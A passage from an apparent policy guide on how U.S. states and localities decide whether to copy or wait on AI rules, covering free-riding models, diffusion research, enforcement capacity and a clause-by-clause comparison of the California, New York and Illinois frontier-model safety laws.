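Some harms during the wait can't be undone either, such as a child's death that a chatbot rule would have prevented. Repeal costs don't include these harms, so staff should count them in b, which may be much larger than they first guessed.

### When acting produces the evidence

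So far q has been the same whether the state acts or waits, but a state that acts can study its own rule. Suppose the leader's evidence has a 10% chance of arriving, while the state's own rule has a 90% chance of producing evidence within two years. Acting is then worth $14.2 million and waiting $2.9 million.

Besides passing the law, the state has to measure the problem beforehand, collect data from the companies and pay someone to analyse it. If it only passes the law, q stays at 0.1 and acting is worth $3.4 million. The measurement is therefore worth up to $10.9 million to the state, which is a rough guide to how much to spend on it. A legislature that doesn't intend to measure anything shouldn't use the higher estimate of what acting is worth to justify the law.

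The state's evidence would also help other states. For another state in the same position, it would raise q from 0.1 to 0.9 and the value of waiting from $2.9 million to $16.3 million. That is a gain of $13.4 million for each state that watches, or about $660 million for the other 49 if they are all alike, and none of it goes to the state that produced the evidence.

### Why everyone may wait

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country", and Americans have quoted him in favour of state experiments ever since. But if a policy trial costs one state money and helps all of them, each state would like another to run it. Letting others pay for a trial and then using what they learned is called free-riding. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, described how free-riding makes politicians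 who want to stay in office less willing to experiment.

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, shows how bad this can get. Suppose every government gains 10 if at least one of them tries a rule, and each government that tries it loses 3. Acting guarantees a net gain of 7, while waiting brings 10 if another government acts and nothing if none does. If the governments can't coordinate and all behave alike, each acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally good, which means there is a 30% chance that none of the others will act.

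With two governments, each holds back 30% of the time, so the chance that neither acts is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. With fifty, the chance that the 49 others all hold back must be 30% for any one government, so each holds back about 97.6% of the time. The chance that nobody acts is then 0.3 × 0.976, or about 29%. The larger group is more likely to end up with nothing, and its members gain no more on average than the members of the pair.

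The worked example has the same structure. A state gets $16.3 million if another state produces the evidence, $14.2 million if it produces it itself, and $2.9 million if nobody does. The cost of going first is about 15% of the benefit, so the chance that nobody acts is about 2% with two states and 15% with fifty.

Real governments can talk to each other and share the cost. If fifty governments split a cost of 3, each one's share would be 0.06, for a gain of 10. Some governments also have more to gain than others, so California may act, and Wyoming can safely assume that California will.

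A government gains more by watching others when they are similar to it. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, models two regions that each choose between a familiar policy and an untried one over two periods. The more one region's result reveals about the other, the less likely each is to experiment, because each can free-ride on the other's trial. Adding more regions makes the free-riding worse. This suggests that states have a particularly strong reason to wait on rules for chatbots, since the same products are sold everywhere. Rules on where to build data centres depend more on local land, water and electricity, so results from elsewhere are less of a substitute for a local trial.

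Strumpf's model also gives governments a reason to try different policies. If two policies are untried and a neighbour starts testing one, a region may learn more by testing the other. A state that sees California testing audits of chatbots and New York testing a list of banned features could learn more from trying a third approach than from copying either.

A central government would consider the benefit to all regions. In Strumpf's model, however, it must use the same policy everywhere, so it experiments more than the regions would only if they are similar enough. Cai and Treisman (2007) challenge the assumption of a uniform policy in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*. China's hundreds of local trials show that a central government can test a policy in some places first. An American state could do the same on a smaller scale by paying one county or school district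 to try a rule and share the results with the rest.

### When governments can choose their moment

The counties in the cascade example decided in a fixed order. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies investors who can choose when to act. Each investor's decision reveals some of what that investor knows, so everyone has a reason to let the others go first, although each loses something by waiting.

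In the Ash and Birch example, either county can now adopt the rule this year or wait until next year, and their staff still reach the right verdict 70% of the time. The rule brings a gain of 4 if it is good and a loss of 6 if it is bad, and a year's delay reduces its value by 10%. If Ash's staff like the rule, adopting it now is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6, or 1.

Suppose Ash knew that Birch would act at once if Birch's staff liked the rule too. There is a 58% chance that they do. If Birch acts, the probability that the rule is good rises to 0.84, and adopting it is worth about 2.45. Waiting is therefore worth 0.58 × 2.45 × 0.9, or 1.28, which is more than the 1 Ash would get by acting now. But Birch can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns anything from the other.

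In equilibrium, a county whose staff like the rule adopts it at once 78% of the time and waits 22% of the time. This is just enough waiting to lower the value of watching to 1, which is what each county would get if it couldn't see the other, so the delay cancels the whole benefit of learning from each other. If the staff in both counties like the rule, there is about a 5% chance that both wait, take each other's inaction as a bad sign, and never adopt it.

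Chamley and Gale show that beyond a certain point, adding investors only increases the number who delay. With very many investors, a period of little investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. The danger of a collapse caused by herding is greatest when everyone can react very quickly, and it disappears when the time between decisions is long enough. Legislatures that meet once a year or every other year may therefore be less prone to such a collapse than officials who can issue guidance at any time.

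Chatbot laws look like a surge and broad laws on high-risk systems look more like a collapse, but well-publicised incidents and federal policy could have produced both patterns. Ash could also just ask Birch what its staff concluded, as in the cascade example.

### Which governments experiment, and with what

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, add political ideology. In the model, everyone knows how left-wing or right-wing a new policy is, but not how well it works until a government tries it. Governments choose a policy in the first period and can change it in the second. In one version they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they can also learn from each other's.

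Strongly ideological governments choose the policy closest to their views, whatever its results. Moderate governments care enough about results to try a policy from the other side and drop it if it fails. When governments can watch each other, fewer of them experiment.

A follower should therefore pay most attention to moderate governments. A state that adopted an AI rule because its majority strongly favours regulation would probably keep it even if the results were mediocre, but if a state with a divided government keeps the same rule for years, the results were probably acceptable. In *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, McCann (2014) similarly predicts from the model that moderate states become more likely to adopt a policy the longer other moderate states keep it.

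Volden and colleagues' other main result is that even governments that never look at each other can produce S-shaped adoption curves and clusters of similar adopters. Much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could therefore have come from governments acting independently. Gilardi (2010) thought this view of the evidence might be "excessively gloomy", but agreed that researchers had found it hard to show that governments learn from each other.

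*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two districts that want somewhat different policies. Each picks a version, decides whether to pay for an experiment that might improve it, and then either keeps its own version or switches to the other district's. It would be best for both to try similar versions, so that either could use the other's success. But they often choose versions that are further apart than they really want, because each is trying to make its own version less attractive to copy so that the other district has to experiment too.

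For example, suppose an experiment costs 0.3, has an even chance of success and adds 1 to the value of the policy if it succeeds. Two districts want policies that are 0.6 apart on a scale, and each loses d²/2 from a policy that is d away from the one it wants. They would do best together by trying policies 0.3 apart, but when each chooses separately, they try policies about 0.67 apart.

Leaders seem unlikely to make their AI laws hard to copy on purpose. In the basic model a district doesn't care whether anyone copies it, but governors and bill sponsors usually enjoy being copied. A state with strict rules may also want its neighbours to adopt them so that companies have less reason to leave.

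Callander and Harstad's results about central government may be more relevant. If a central government will later impose one district's policy on both, each district has a reason to experiment and to choose a policy the other could accept. A state that expects Congress to base a national AI law on the best state law would have a similar reason to act early. A federal law that only blocked state rules would not adopt any state's policy, and states that feared such a law would have less reason to experiment.

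### Politicians who want to be first

The obvious objection to all these models is that politicians often like going first. Strumpf quotes Tommy Thompson, governor of Wisconsin during the welfare reforms of the 1990s, on "governors who are so darn competitive". An ambitious governor may care more about a national reputation than what a trial costs the state.

But when Strumpf adds such ambition to the model, it can lead to either more experiments or fewer. If voters reward the politician who runs the most successful experiment, only those who experiment can win, so there are more experiments. If voters instead reward whoever has the best current results, an ambitious politician does better to stick with the familiar policy, because a new one is likely to do worse at first. There are then fewer experiments than if politicians had no ambitions.

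Politicians may also wait to see whether a policy loses votes for governments elsewhere. McCann describes Gilardi's 2010 study of cuts to unemployment benefits, which found that right-wing governments responded more to the electoral consequences of other countries' reforms, while left-wing governments responded more to the policy effects.

State legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and more than six times as many in 2025, according to MultiState, which suggests that many see some advantage in moving early rather than waiting for other states. But introducing a bill takes little effort and can earn its sponsor publicity even if it dies, and only about 12% of the 2025 bills became law. The American Enterprise Institute's *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* found that New York considered 76 bills on the five most common topics in 2025 and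 passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter.

The counts also mix untried rules with copies of earlier ones, such as most of the 2026 chatbot laws. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports that legislators have turned from broad frameworks to narrower rules for specific products and uses. Narrow rules are usually easier to repeal and evaluate, so the worked example supports this shift for a government that wants to act early.

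Every rule that is adopted has a first adopter, so a few early adopters are weak evidence of whether free-riding holds governments back. Counts of laws leave out the rules that no state has adopted because each is waiting for another to try them.

A race to be first doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn much. A sponsor gets most of the credit when the governor signs the bill, long before there are any results. Paying for an evaluation after that mostly helps other states, and a bad result could embarrass the sponsor. Before choosing to wait, a legislature should find out whether the leader has a budget, a deadline and a named person for evaluating its rule. If the leader has none of these, q is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.9.

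## Checking whether your institutions can run the rule

A rule that works for a leader may work less well for a follower with a smaller budget and fewer lawyers. Before copying a rule, a government should check its institutional capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money, time and legal powers it has to write, enforce and revise rules. Four capacities are worth checking separately, because a government can have plenty of one and little of another.

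The first is the capacity to judge evidence. Somebody has to read the leader's results and work out whether they would hold at home. Without such a person, a legislature can only go by how many other governments have adopted the rule. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Overall, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, so many officials wanted rules that they didn't feel ready to judge. Officials have had three years to learn since then, but there is also more to learn about AI now.

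Drafting capacity is the ability to fit a borrowed rule into local law. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) describes a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a template by ALEC, an organisation of conservative legislators and businesses. Indiana's legislators combined several borrowed provisions in a religious freedom law. Soon after passing it, they found that the provisions together let businesses discriminate against LGBT people, and they had to amend the law quickly.

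Enforcement capacity is the ability to find out who a rule covers, check what they do and penalise violations. If a government copies a rule without this capacity, only careful companies pay to comply, and the rule may achieve little else. New York City's hiring law came close to that result.

Finally, a government that copies a rule needs the capacity to revise it, or the leader's mistakes become permanent. Memon and colleagues analysed 36 documents on AI in schools and found that 47% commit the education department to a regular review, and only 28% include a version history. A school district that relied on a document without a version history might not notice that the advice had changed.

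### Smaller governments learn less from others

The best data on capacity and copying come from Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking laws in 675 American cities. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under a similar local law, and imitation by whether the nearest bigger city had such a law.

| Effect on a city's odds of adopting a law | City of 50,000 | City of 500,000 |
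|---|---|---|
| Each extra 1% of the state's population covered by other cities' laws | +3.2% | +4.7% |
| Nearest bigger city has the law | +59% | +34% |

The average city had about a 1.5% chance of adopting a given type of law in a given year, so a 59% increase raises that to about 2.4%. Imitation disappeared in cities of about 1.2 million people. Small cities also worried more about losing business. Having a neighbour of the same size without a smoking law reduced the odds of adoption by 4.2% in a city of 50,000 people, but made no difference in a city of 147,000.

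Imitation was short-lived. When Shipan and Volden looked at what other cities had done two years earlier, the effect of the bigger neighbour was almost half as large, while the effect of learning shrank by less than a quarter. Officials in a small city who are eager to match a bigger neighbour's new AI rule could therefore wait a couple of years and see whether they still want to.

Their measure of learning, the share of people living under a law, would also rise if governments copied one another in a cascade without learning anything. They defend it by pointing out that cities rarely repealed antismoking laws and that health researchers had found the laws effective. Most AI rules are too new for either point to apply.

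A later study, *When the smoke clears* (Shipan and Volden, 2014), avoids this problem by looking at results. It found that states were more likely to follow other states that had succeeded in reducing youth smoking. The effect was stronger in states with professional legislatures and in states whose own cities had already tried such policies. A government's own expertise therefore seems to help it learn from others, so a state that plans to watch a leader because it lacks experts may learn less from doing so. Such a state might do well to start by looking at any of its own cities or school districts that already have a rule on AI.

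### Legislatures with few staff copy more text

States differ greatly in how much help their legislators get. Hansen and colleagues collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, and scored how closely each new law matched the text of earlier ones. Their statistical model separates the decision to adopt a policy from the decision about how much wording to borrow, because a state that never adopts a policy has no text to compare.

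Hansen and colleagues studied 12 state policies and found that less professional legislatures copied more. The most likely reason was too little money for staff, although the evidence for this was inconclusive. They had also expected short sessions to encourage copying, but saw no reason why legislators' salaries should matter. They don't claim that the 12 policies represent all state policies.

A legislature with few staff also depends more on whoever supplies the text of its bills. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* that legislators were more likely to rely on bills written by ALEC when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business.

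By contrast, Mary Kroeger found that legislators with more experience and resources introduce more of ALEC's bills, according to LSE's *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*. Both findings may be true, because experienced legislators probably introduce more bills of every kind, including templates, and can still work in a legislature that has too few staff to rewrite them. A bill with a well-resourced sponsor may therefore not have been written locally.

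Copying seems to make laws less effective. Route Fifty (2022) reports on a study by Jansa and Robert Dorrell of state laws on bullying, youth vaping and organ donation. They measured how much of each law came from other states, then compared that with survey data on teenagers and with donor registrations. Copied laws were about 12% less successful than tailored ones, but still better than no law.

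Jansa thinks the copiers missed out on negotiation, which brings in the people who will carry out the law and reveals problems early. But the study doesn't establish the reason, and weak enforcement could also explain some of the 12%. Legislatures that copy tend to have few staff, and their states may also have small agencies. Rewriting the text wouldn't fix weak enforcement, so a state with little money should consider this possibility before spending it all on drafting.

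### Why the studies of AI laws disagree

If capacity matters, well-staffed legislatures should lead on AI. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, counted AI bills in 43 states in the 2023–24 sessions and found roughly this pattern. California, New York and Massachusetts, which have some of the most professional legislatures, had many bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one each. Exceptions included Virginia, which ranked 33rd for professionalism but fifth for AI bills, and Texas, which ranked 24th and seventh.

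In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found that neither legislative professionalism nor adoption by neighbouring states had a significant effect on whether a state introduced or passed an AI bill. Their event history analysis covered the years up to 2022, when states introduced 181 AI bills and enacted 27. States were less likely to act when unemployment or inflation was high. There was weak evidence that larger economies and full Democratic control made adoption more likely.

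Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Langehennig compared raw counts, but six of the ten most professional legislatures were under Democratic control, and several of them belong to very large states. Parinandi and colleagues tried to separate these influences, but they had only 27 laws, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Their inflation figure is also national, so it can help explain when states acted, but not why Colorado acted and Wyoming didn't.

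The kind of law also matters. Many early laws promoted AI or set up a group to study it, which a legislature can do without many experts. Utah's 2020 law, for instance, created a partnership between universities and companies. Capacity may matter much more for a law that regulates hiring software. Party did matter more for such laws. Democratic legislators were almost certain to vote for the consumer-protection bills that reached a final vote, compared with about 84% of Republicans, but votes on the other AI bills showed no clear party pattern.

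The period also limits what the study can show. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because it ended in 2022. He thought consumer groups and large technology companies had been driving the bills, and he expected states to copy each other more in the years ahead, as they have since done with the chatbot laws of 2026.

Memon and colleagues didn't find the expected link with resources either. States that spent more per pupil were no more likely to cover teacher training or budgets in their AI guidance. The training result means little because only three of the 36 documents don't mention training. The budget result is firmer because about half the documents mention budgets, and median spending was almost the same in the two groups ($17,785 and $17,102 per pupil).

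A poor education department can write the words "professional development" as easily as a rich one. The study by Memon and colleagues records what the guidance documents cover, but whether anybody then trains the teachers is probably a better sign of capacity. The researchers suspect that limited resources explain why so many departments relied on outside organisations for their text. They also found that the documents rarely specify who will do the work. Oklahoma's guidance, for example, gives several tasks to "District Technology Teams" without saying which employees should be on them.

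These studies measure different things (bills, laws, copied wording and topics), but none measures whether a state can enforce an AI rule, so officials can't use them to check whether their own state can.

### Getting evidence to the people who decide

Many states have tried to build expertise by setting up a committee to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. It scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, the reports earned 83% of the possible points on benefits and 58% on risks. For health care, the figures were 63% and 47%. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

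A follower can use another state's report as a free source of expertise, but should check what the committee was for, since 11 of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive. Committees also may not lead to more regulation. Parinandi and colleagues found that legislators who sit on the committee handling a consumer-protection bill are more likely to vote for it, not that states with AI committees pass more consumer-protection laws, as Migineishvili and colleagues report.

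Officials seem to want good evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued large studies more than small ones but, on average, did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Ignoring that difference may be a mistake when a policy depends on the staff who carry it out.

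In the second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect for one briefing, but reminder letters are among the easiest policies to copy, because a town that already sends tax bills needs no new experts to send them.

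American cities made less use of evidence, even from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run to improve their letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. The biggest factor was whether the city was already sending the message before the trial. Cities kept the new version 67% of the time if they were, and 12% of the time if the trial had introduced a new message.

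The likely reason is inertia. Once staff have changed a letter that goes out every year, the new wording goes out again without any further decision, whereas a new letter needs someone to take responsibility for it. The same could easily happen with AI rules. A city that wants to know which of its suppliers use AI will probably get more lasting results by adding three questions to its existing purchasing form than by creating a separate AI register. A state could add a question about hiring software to a form that employers already file every year.

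Both studies are about simple messages. An AI rule involves far more work and more opposition, so inertia is, if anything, a bigger worry.

### What each kind of rule requires of an agency

Two rules aimed at the same harm can need very different amounts of enforcement. The table compares five common designs.

| Design | What the agency has to do | Main risk if it has too few staff |
|---|---|---|
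| Disclosure | Check that the notice appears and is accurate | Companies whose use of AI is invisible stay silent |
| Impact assessments | Read long documents and judge the reasoning | Companies file standard text that nobody reads |
| Independent audits | Check the auditors and find companies that skipped the audit | Companies publish only good results |
| Incident reports | Define an incident, follow up reports and look for missing ones | A low count could mean safety or silence |
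| Private lawsuits | Very little, because courts and private lawyers do the work | Lawyers pursue the cases that pay best |

A disclosure rule is the cheapest kind to enforce if anyone can see a violation, as when a chatbot must tell users it isn't human. Disclosure is much harder to enforce against employers, as New York City found.

Impact assessments need the most expert readers. If nobody at the agency can tell a careful assessment from a careless one, companies will soon notice. The assessments may still be useful as evidence if something goes wrong, so a small agency could ask companies to keep them on file and only read them itself during an investigation.

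Audits move some of the expert work to private firms, but the agency then has to watch the auditors. Under many audit rules, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Incident reporting suits a field with few companies, such as frontier models, because the agency's staff can get to know all of them. Even then, one company may report more incidents than another because it looks harder for them.

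Private lawsuits need the fewest public employees. Illinois and Texas passed laws on the collection of fingerprints and face scans in 2008 and 2009, respectively. Illinois let individuals sue, and they filed many cases, including one that Facebook settled for $650 million. Texas left enforcement to its attorney general, who first sued under the law in 2022. That case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, so public enforcement can be powerful, but in Texas it took 13 years to start.

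Private enforcement is also hard to control. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could owe damages for every scan, which exposed some employers to enormous claims, and legislators limited the damages the next year. A government that relies on lawsuits because it lacks inspectors will need good drafters, since a vague definition will lead to years of litigation.

### A staffing estimate for an audit rule

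A rough estimate of the workload can show whether a rule is realistic. Suppose a state requires the roughly 2,000 employers that use hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to send the report to the labour department. The figures below are assumptions, and an official should replace them with figures from a similar programme in their own state.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Total hours |
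|---|---|---|---|
| Check that reports are complete | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Review a sample of audits closely | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Check employers that filed nothing | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Handle complaints | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| Investigate likely violations | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Write guidance and answer questions | | | 1,000 |
| Total | | | 9,800 |

After holidays, training and meetings, one employee has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for this work, so the state needs about 6.5 people. At $140,000 each, including benefits and office costs, they would cost about $915,000 a year.

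If the legislature pays for only two people, they have 3,000 hours between them. Guidance and completeness checks would take all of that time, so the department would collect every report but have no time to investigate anyone. It would do better to check fewer reports and keep some time for investigations. A language model could probably do most of the completeness checks, which would free the equivalent of about 1.3 people.

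The length of an investigation is the most uncertain assumption. If employers resist and each case takes 300 hours, the state needs 8.5 people.

This cost can change whether a state should act at all. In the worked example on waiting, the rule on hiring software brought an average benefit of $0.4 million a year. If that figure left out the $0.9 million annual cost of enforcement, the rule would actually lose an average of $0.5 million a year. The state should then wait, unless it can find a cheaper design or learn something valuable from its own trial.

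Small governments pay more per employer for the same enforcement. Suppose another state has 200 such employers and its workload shrinks in proportion, except for the 1,000 hours of guidance. It needs 1,880 hours, or about 1.25 people, and spends about $880 per employer, compared with $460 in the larger state. It also has to find one person who can review statistics, question employers and prepare a legal case.

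### Borrowing capacity from other governments

Governments can share some of this work. The best-known attempt for AI is the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José started in late 2023. Its members share templates for AI policies and contract clauses, and a fact sheet on which a company explains how its AI system works, what data it uses and how well it performs. Several hundred public agencies had joined by 2025.

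A ready-made contract clause can save weeks of work for a city without a lawyer who knows AI, and companies may take a form more seriously if hundreds of possible customers use it. But membership isn't a good measure of use, because an agency can join and never put the clauses in a contract. Membership also doesn't show whether members buy better systems than other agencies do. The company fills in its own fact sheet, so somebody at the city still has to notice if an answer is evasive. The templates deal mainly with AI that governments buy and use themselves, so they would be little help to a state that wants to regulate private employers.

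Schools can borrow in a similar way. Memon and colleagues found that the guidance from Michigan, Montana and North Carolina includes scoring sheets for comparing suppliers, and Ohio's includes a template policy for schools. Rhode Island advises schools to set a maximum price in AI contracts. A district elsewhere could use any of these immediately, although it would need someone to score the suppliers.

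States can also share purchasing. Through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing programme run by the states' procurement officials, one state holds the competition and negotiates a main contract that others can join. A small state gets terms it could not have negotiated alone. But if the lead state forgot to require bias testing, everyone who joins may end up without it too. A contract also binds only the companies that sell to the government, and each buyer still has to check that the supplier keeps its promises.

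Shared enforcement is harder, but privacy regulators have begun to try it. In April 2025, officials from seven states, including California, Colorado and Indiana, formed the Consortium of Privacy Regulators to share expertise and coordinate investigations. That September, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly contacted companies that appeared to be ignoring a browser signal that tells websites not to sell a person's data. A similar group could share the work of enforcing AI laws, with one state testing a chatbot and the others using the results.

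Ten small states like the one above would need about 12.5 people if each enforced the audit rule alone, but about 6.5 if they shared one set of guidance. Sharing would also let them hire a statistician and an investigator instead of looking for people who can do both jobs. Each state would still need its own legal authority to bring a case, and the biggest members might choose the cases that matter most to them. The estimate assumes that all ten states have the same rule. If each writes its own definition of hiring software, much of the shared guidance becomes useless, and an investigator has to learn ten laws.

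## Copying a rule and deciding what to change

A government that adopts a leader's rule still has to decide which clauses to keep. Identical wording can be valuable in itself, depending on who has to obey the rule and where they operate.

### When the same wording is worth having

Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they offer them nationwide. Suppose one state makes these companies plan for accidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and a second state sets the threshold at 30. Few accidents would fall between the two numbers, so the second state's residents would hardly be safer. But every company would have to redo its risk assessments and keep track of two definitions.

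Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to apply one set of definitions, plus $20,000 to file its documents in each state. Ten states with identical definitions would cost it $1.2 million a year, while ten states with different definitions would cost it $10.2 million. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the extra $9 million is 1.8% of revenue, which is unwelcome but manageable. A chatbot start-up with revenue of $5 million couldn't pay it, so the case for identical wording is even stronger when a rule also covers small companies that sell nationally.

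Governments also benefit from using the same definitions. Two agencies that define an incident the same way can compare their counts, and when a court in one state rules on a definition, officials elsewhere get some idea of what their own courts might decide.

Local fit matters more when a rule depends on local conditions or staff. A county that limits how much water a data centre may use needs to base the limit on its own water supply. A school district that copies a policy requiring a privacy officer to approve every app must have someone in that job. Many rules contain some clauses that can be copied and others that need a local decision. A state could borrow a definition of hiring software, because the same vendors sell to employers everywhere, and still decide for itself which office takes complaints.

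### How three states ended up with nearly the same law

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois are the best AI example of deliberate copying. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Each company chooses its own methods, but the state can penalise it for breaking its own promises.

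New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California acted. That version differed from California's law. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original text and replaced it with one that follows California's closely.

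Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
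| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
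| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Same | Same |
| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The rows on who and what the laws cover are nearly all the same, and most of the differences are in procedure. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that even New York's official statement of why the law is needed mostly repeats California's. They think New York left out California's whistleblower clauses because its existing law may already protect the employees they cover.

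Illinois borrowed from both leaders. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) traces SB 315's whistleblower protections to California and its registration and fee to New York. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), was much closer to a copy of California's SB 53. It had California's 15-day deadline and $1 million penalty cap, and planned a public computing cluster called "ILCompute", after California's "CalCompute". The law that passed five months later had New York's deadline and penalties and did not include ILCompute.

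Illinois added the audits itself. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check this every year, with access to unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates the usual risk that the auditor will be lenient.

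### Whether later versions are better

Political scientists use the term "reinvention" when later adopters change a policy as it spreads. Henry Glick and Scott Hays studied it in 1991 using living-will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. California passed the first in 1976, with many restrictions. Later adopters tended to make their laws less restrictive, and some early adopters amended theirs. In 1996, Hays tested the idea on other policies, including crime victims' compensation and public funding of election campaigns, and found that the direction of change varied by policy.

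If living wills are typical, a follower that copies the first version of a rule may also copy compromises that only the first legislature needed. But a later version may differ because legislators had learned something or just because they faced different lobbyists, so it isn't necessarily an improvement.

Dates help to tell these apart. Hochul agreed on her changes in December 2025, before SB 53 had taken effect, so she can't have been responding to its results. She gave no public explanation, but Phillips-Robins and Singer think California's version seemed less vulnerable to attacks from industry. Illinois acted six months after SB 53 took effect, but California's first yearly summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so Illinois legislators had no official results to learn from either.

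SB 53 didn't require anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. Illinois legislators may have added audits for that reason, which would be sensible but wouldn't be learning from experience, since anyone could see the gap in the law's text. Legislators in California and New York had thought of audits too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. New York's bill also had one until fierce opposition got it removed. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the technology lobby also fought hard in Illinois, but without Anthropic and OpenAI.

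Politics probably explains most of the differences between the three laws. A fourth state should treat the audit clause as promising but untested. The first audit reports are unlikely to appear before late 2028.

### Going through the text clause by clause

If Oregon wants to copy these laws, its drafters should work from the statutes, because summaries contain mistakes. For example, the comparison in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) shows no registration statement or fee for New York, but the amended act requires both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a ban on local AI rules among the features Illinois added, though SB 53 already had a narrower one.

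Oregon should copy definitions and thresholds word for word, including the exceptions, because small edits can change who is covered. In California, a "frontier developer" includes a company that has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. Illinois left out that phrase, so a company halfway through its first big training run might argue that the Illinois law doesn't cover it yet. New York requires companies to describe how they "handle" risks, while California uses "approach". Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, suspects that this makes no practical difference, but every company's lawyers will have to consider whether it does.

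If a definition seems wrong, adding a separate duty is usually better than editing the definition. All three laws have a clause that treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Oregon could leave the shared definition of an incident unchanged and add a sentence requiring companies to report any theft of weights. Illinois added its audits in the same way.

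The clauses on the enforcer and procedure have to change because they rely on California's Office of Emergency Services, which Oregon doesn't have. The drafters should look for an agency that can do the same job, which may not be the one with the most similar name. New York, for example, chose its financial regulator. Oregon could also copy the fee that New York and Illinois charge large developers to cover the cost of running the law.

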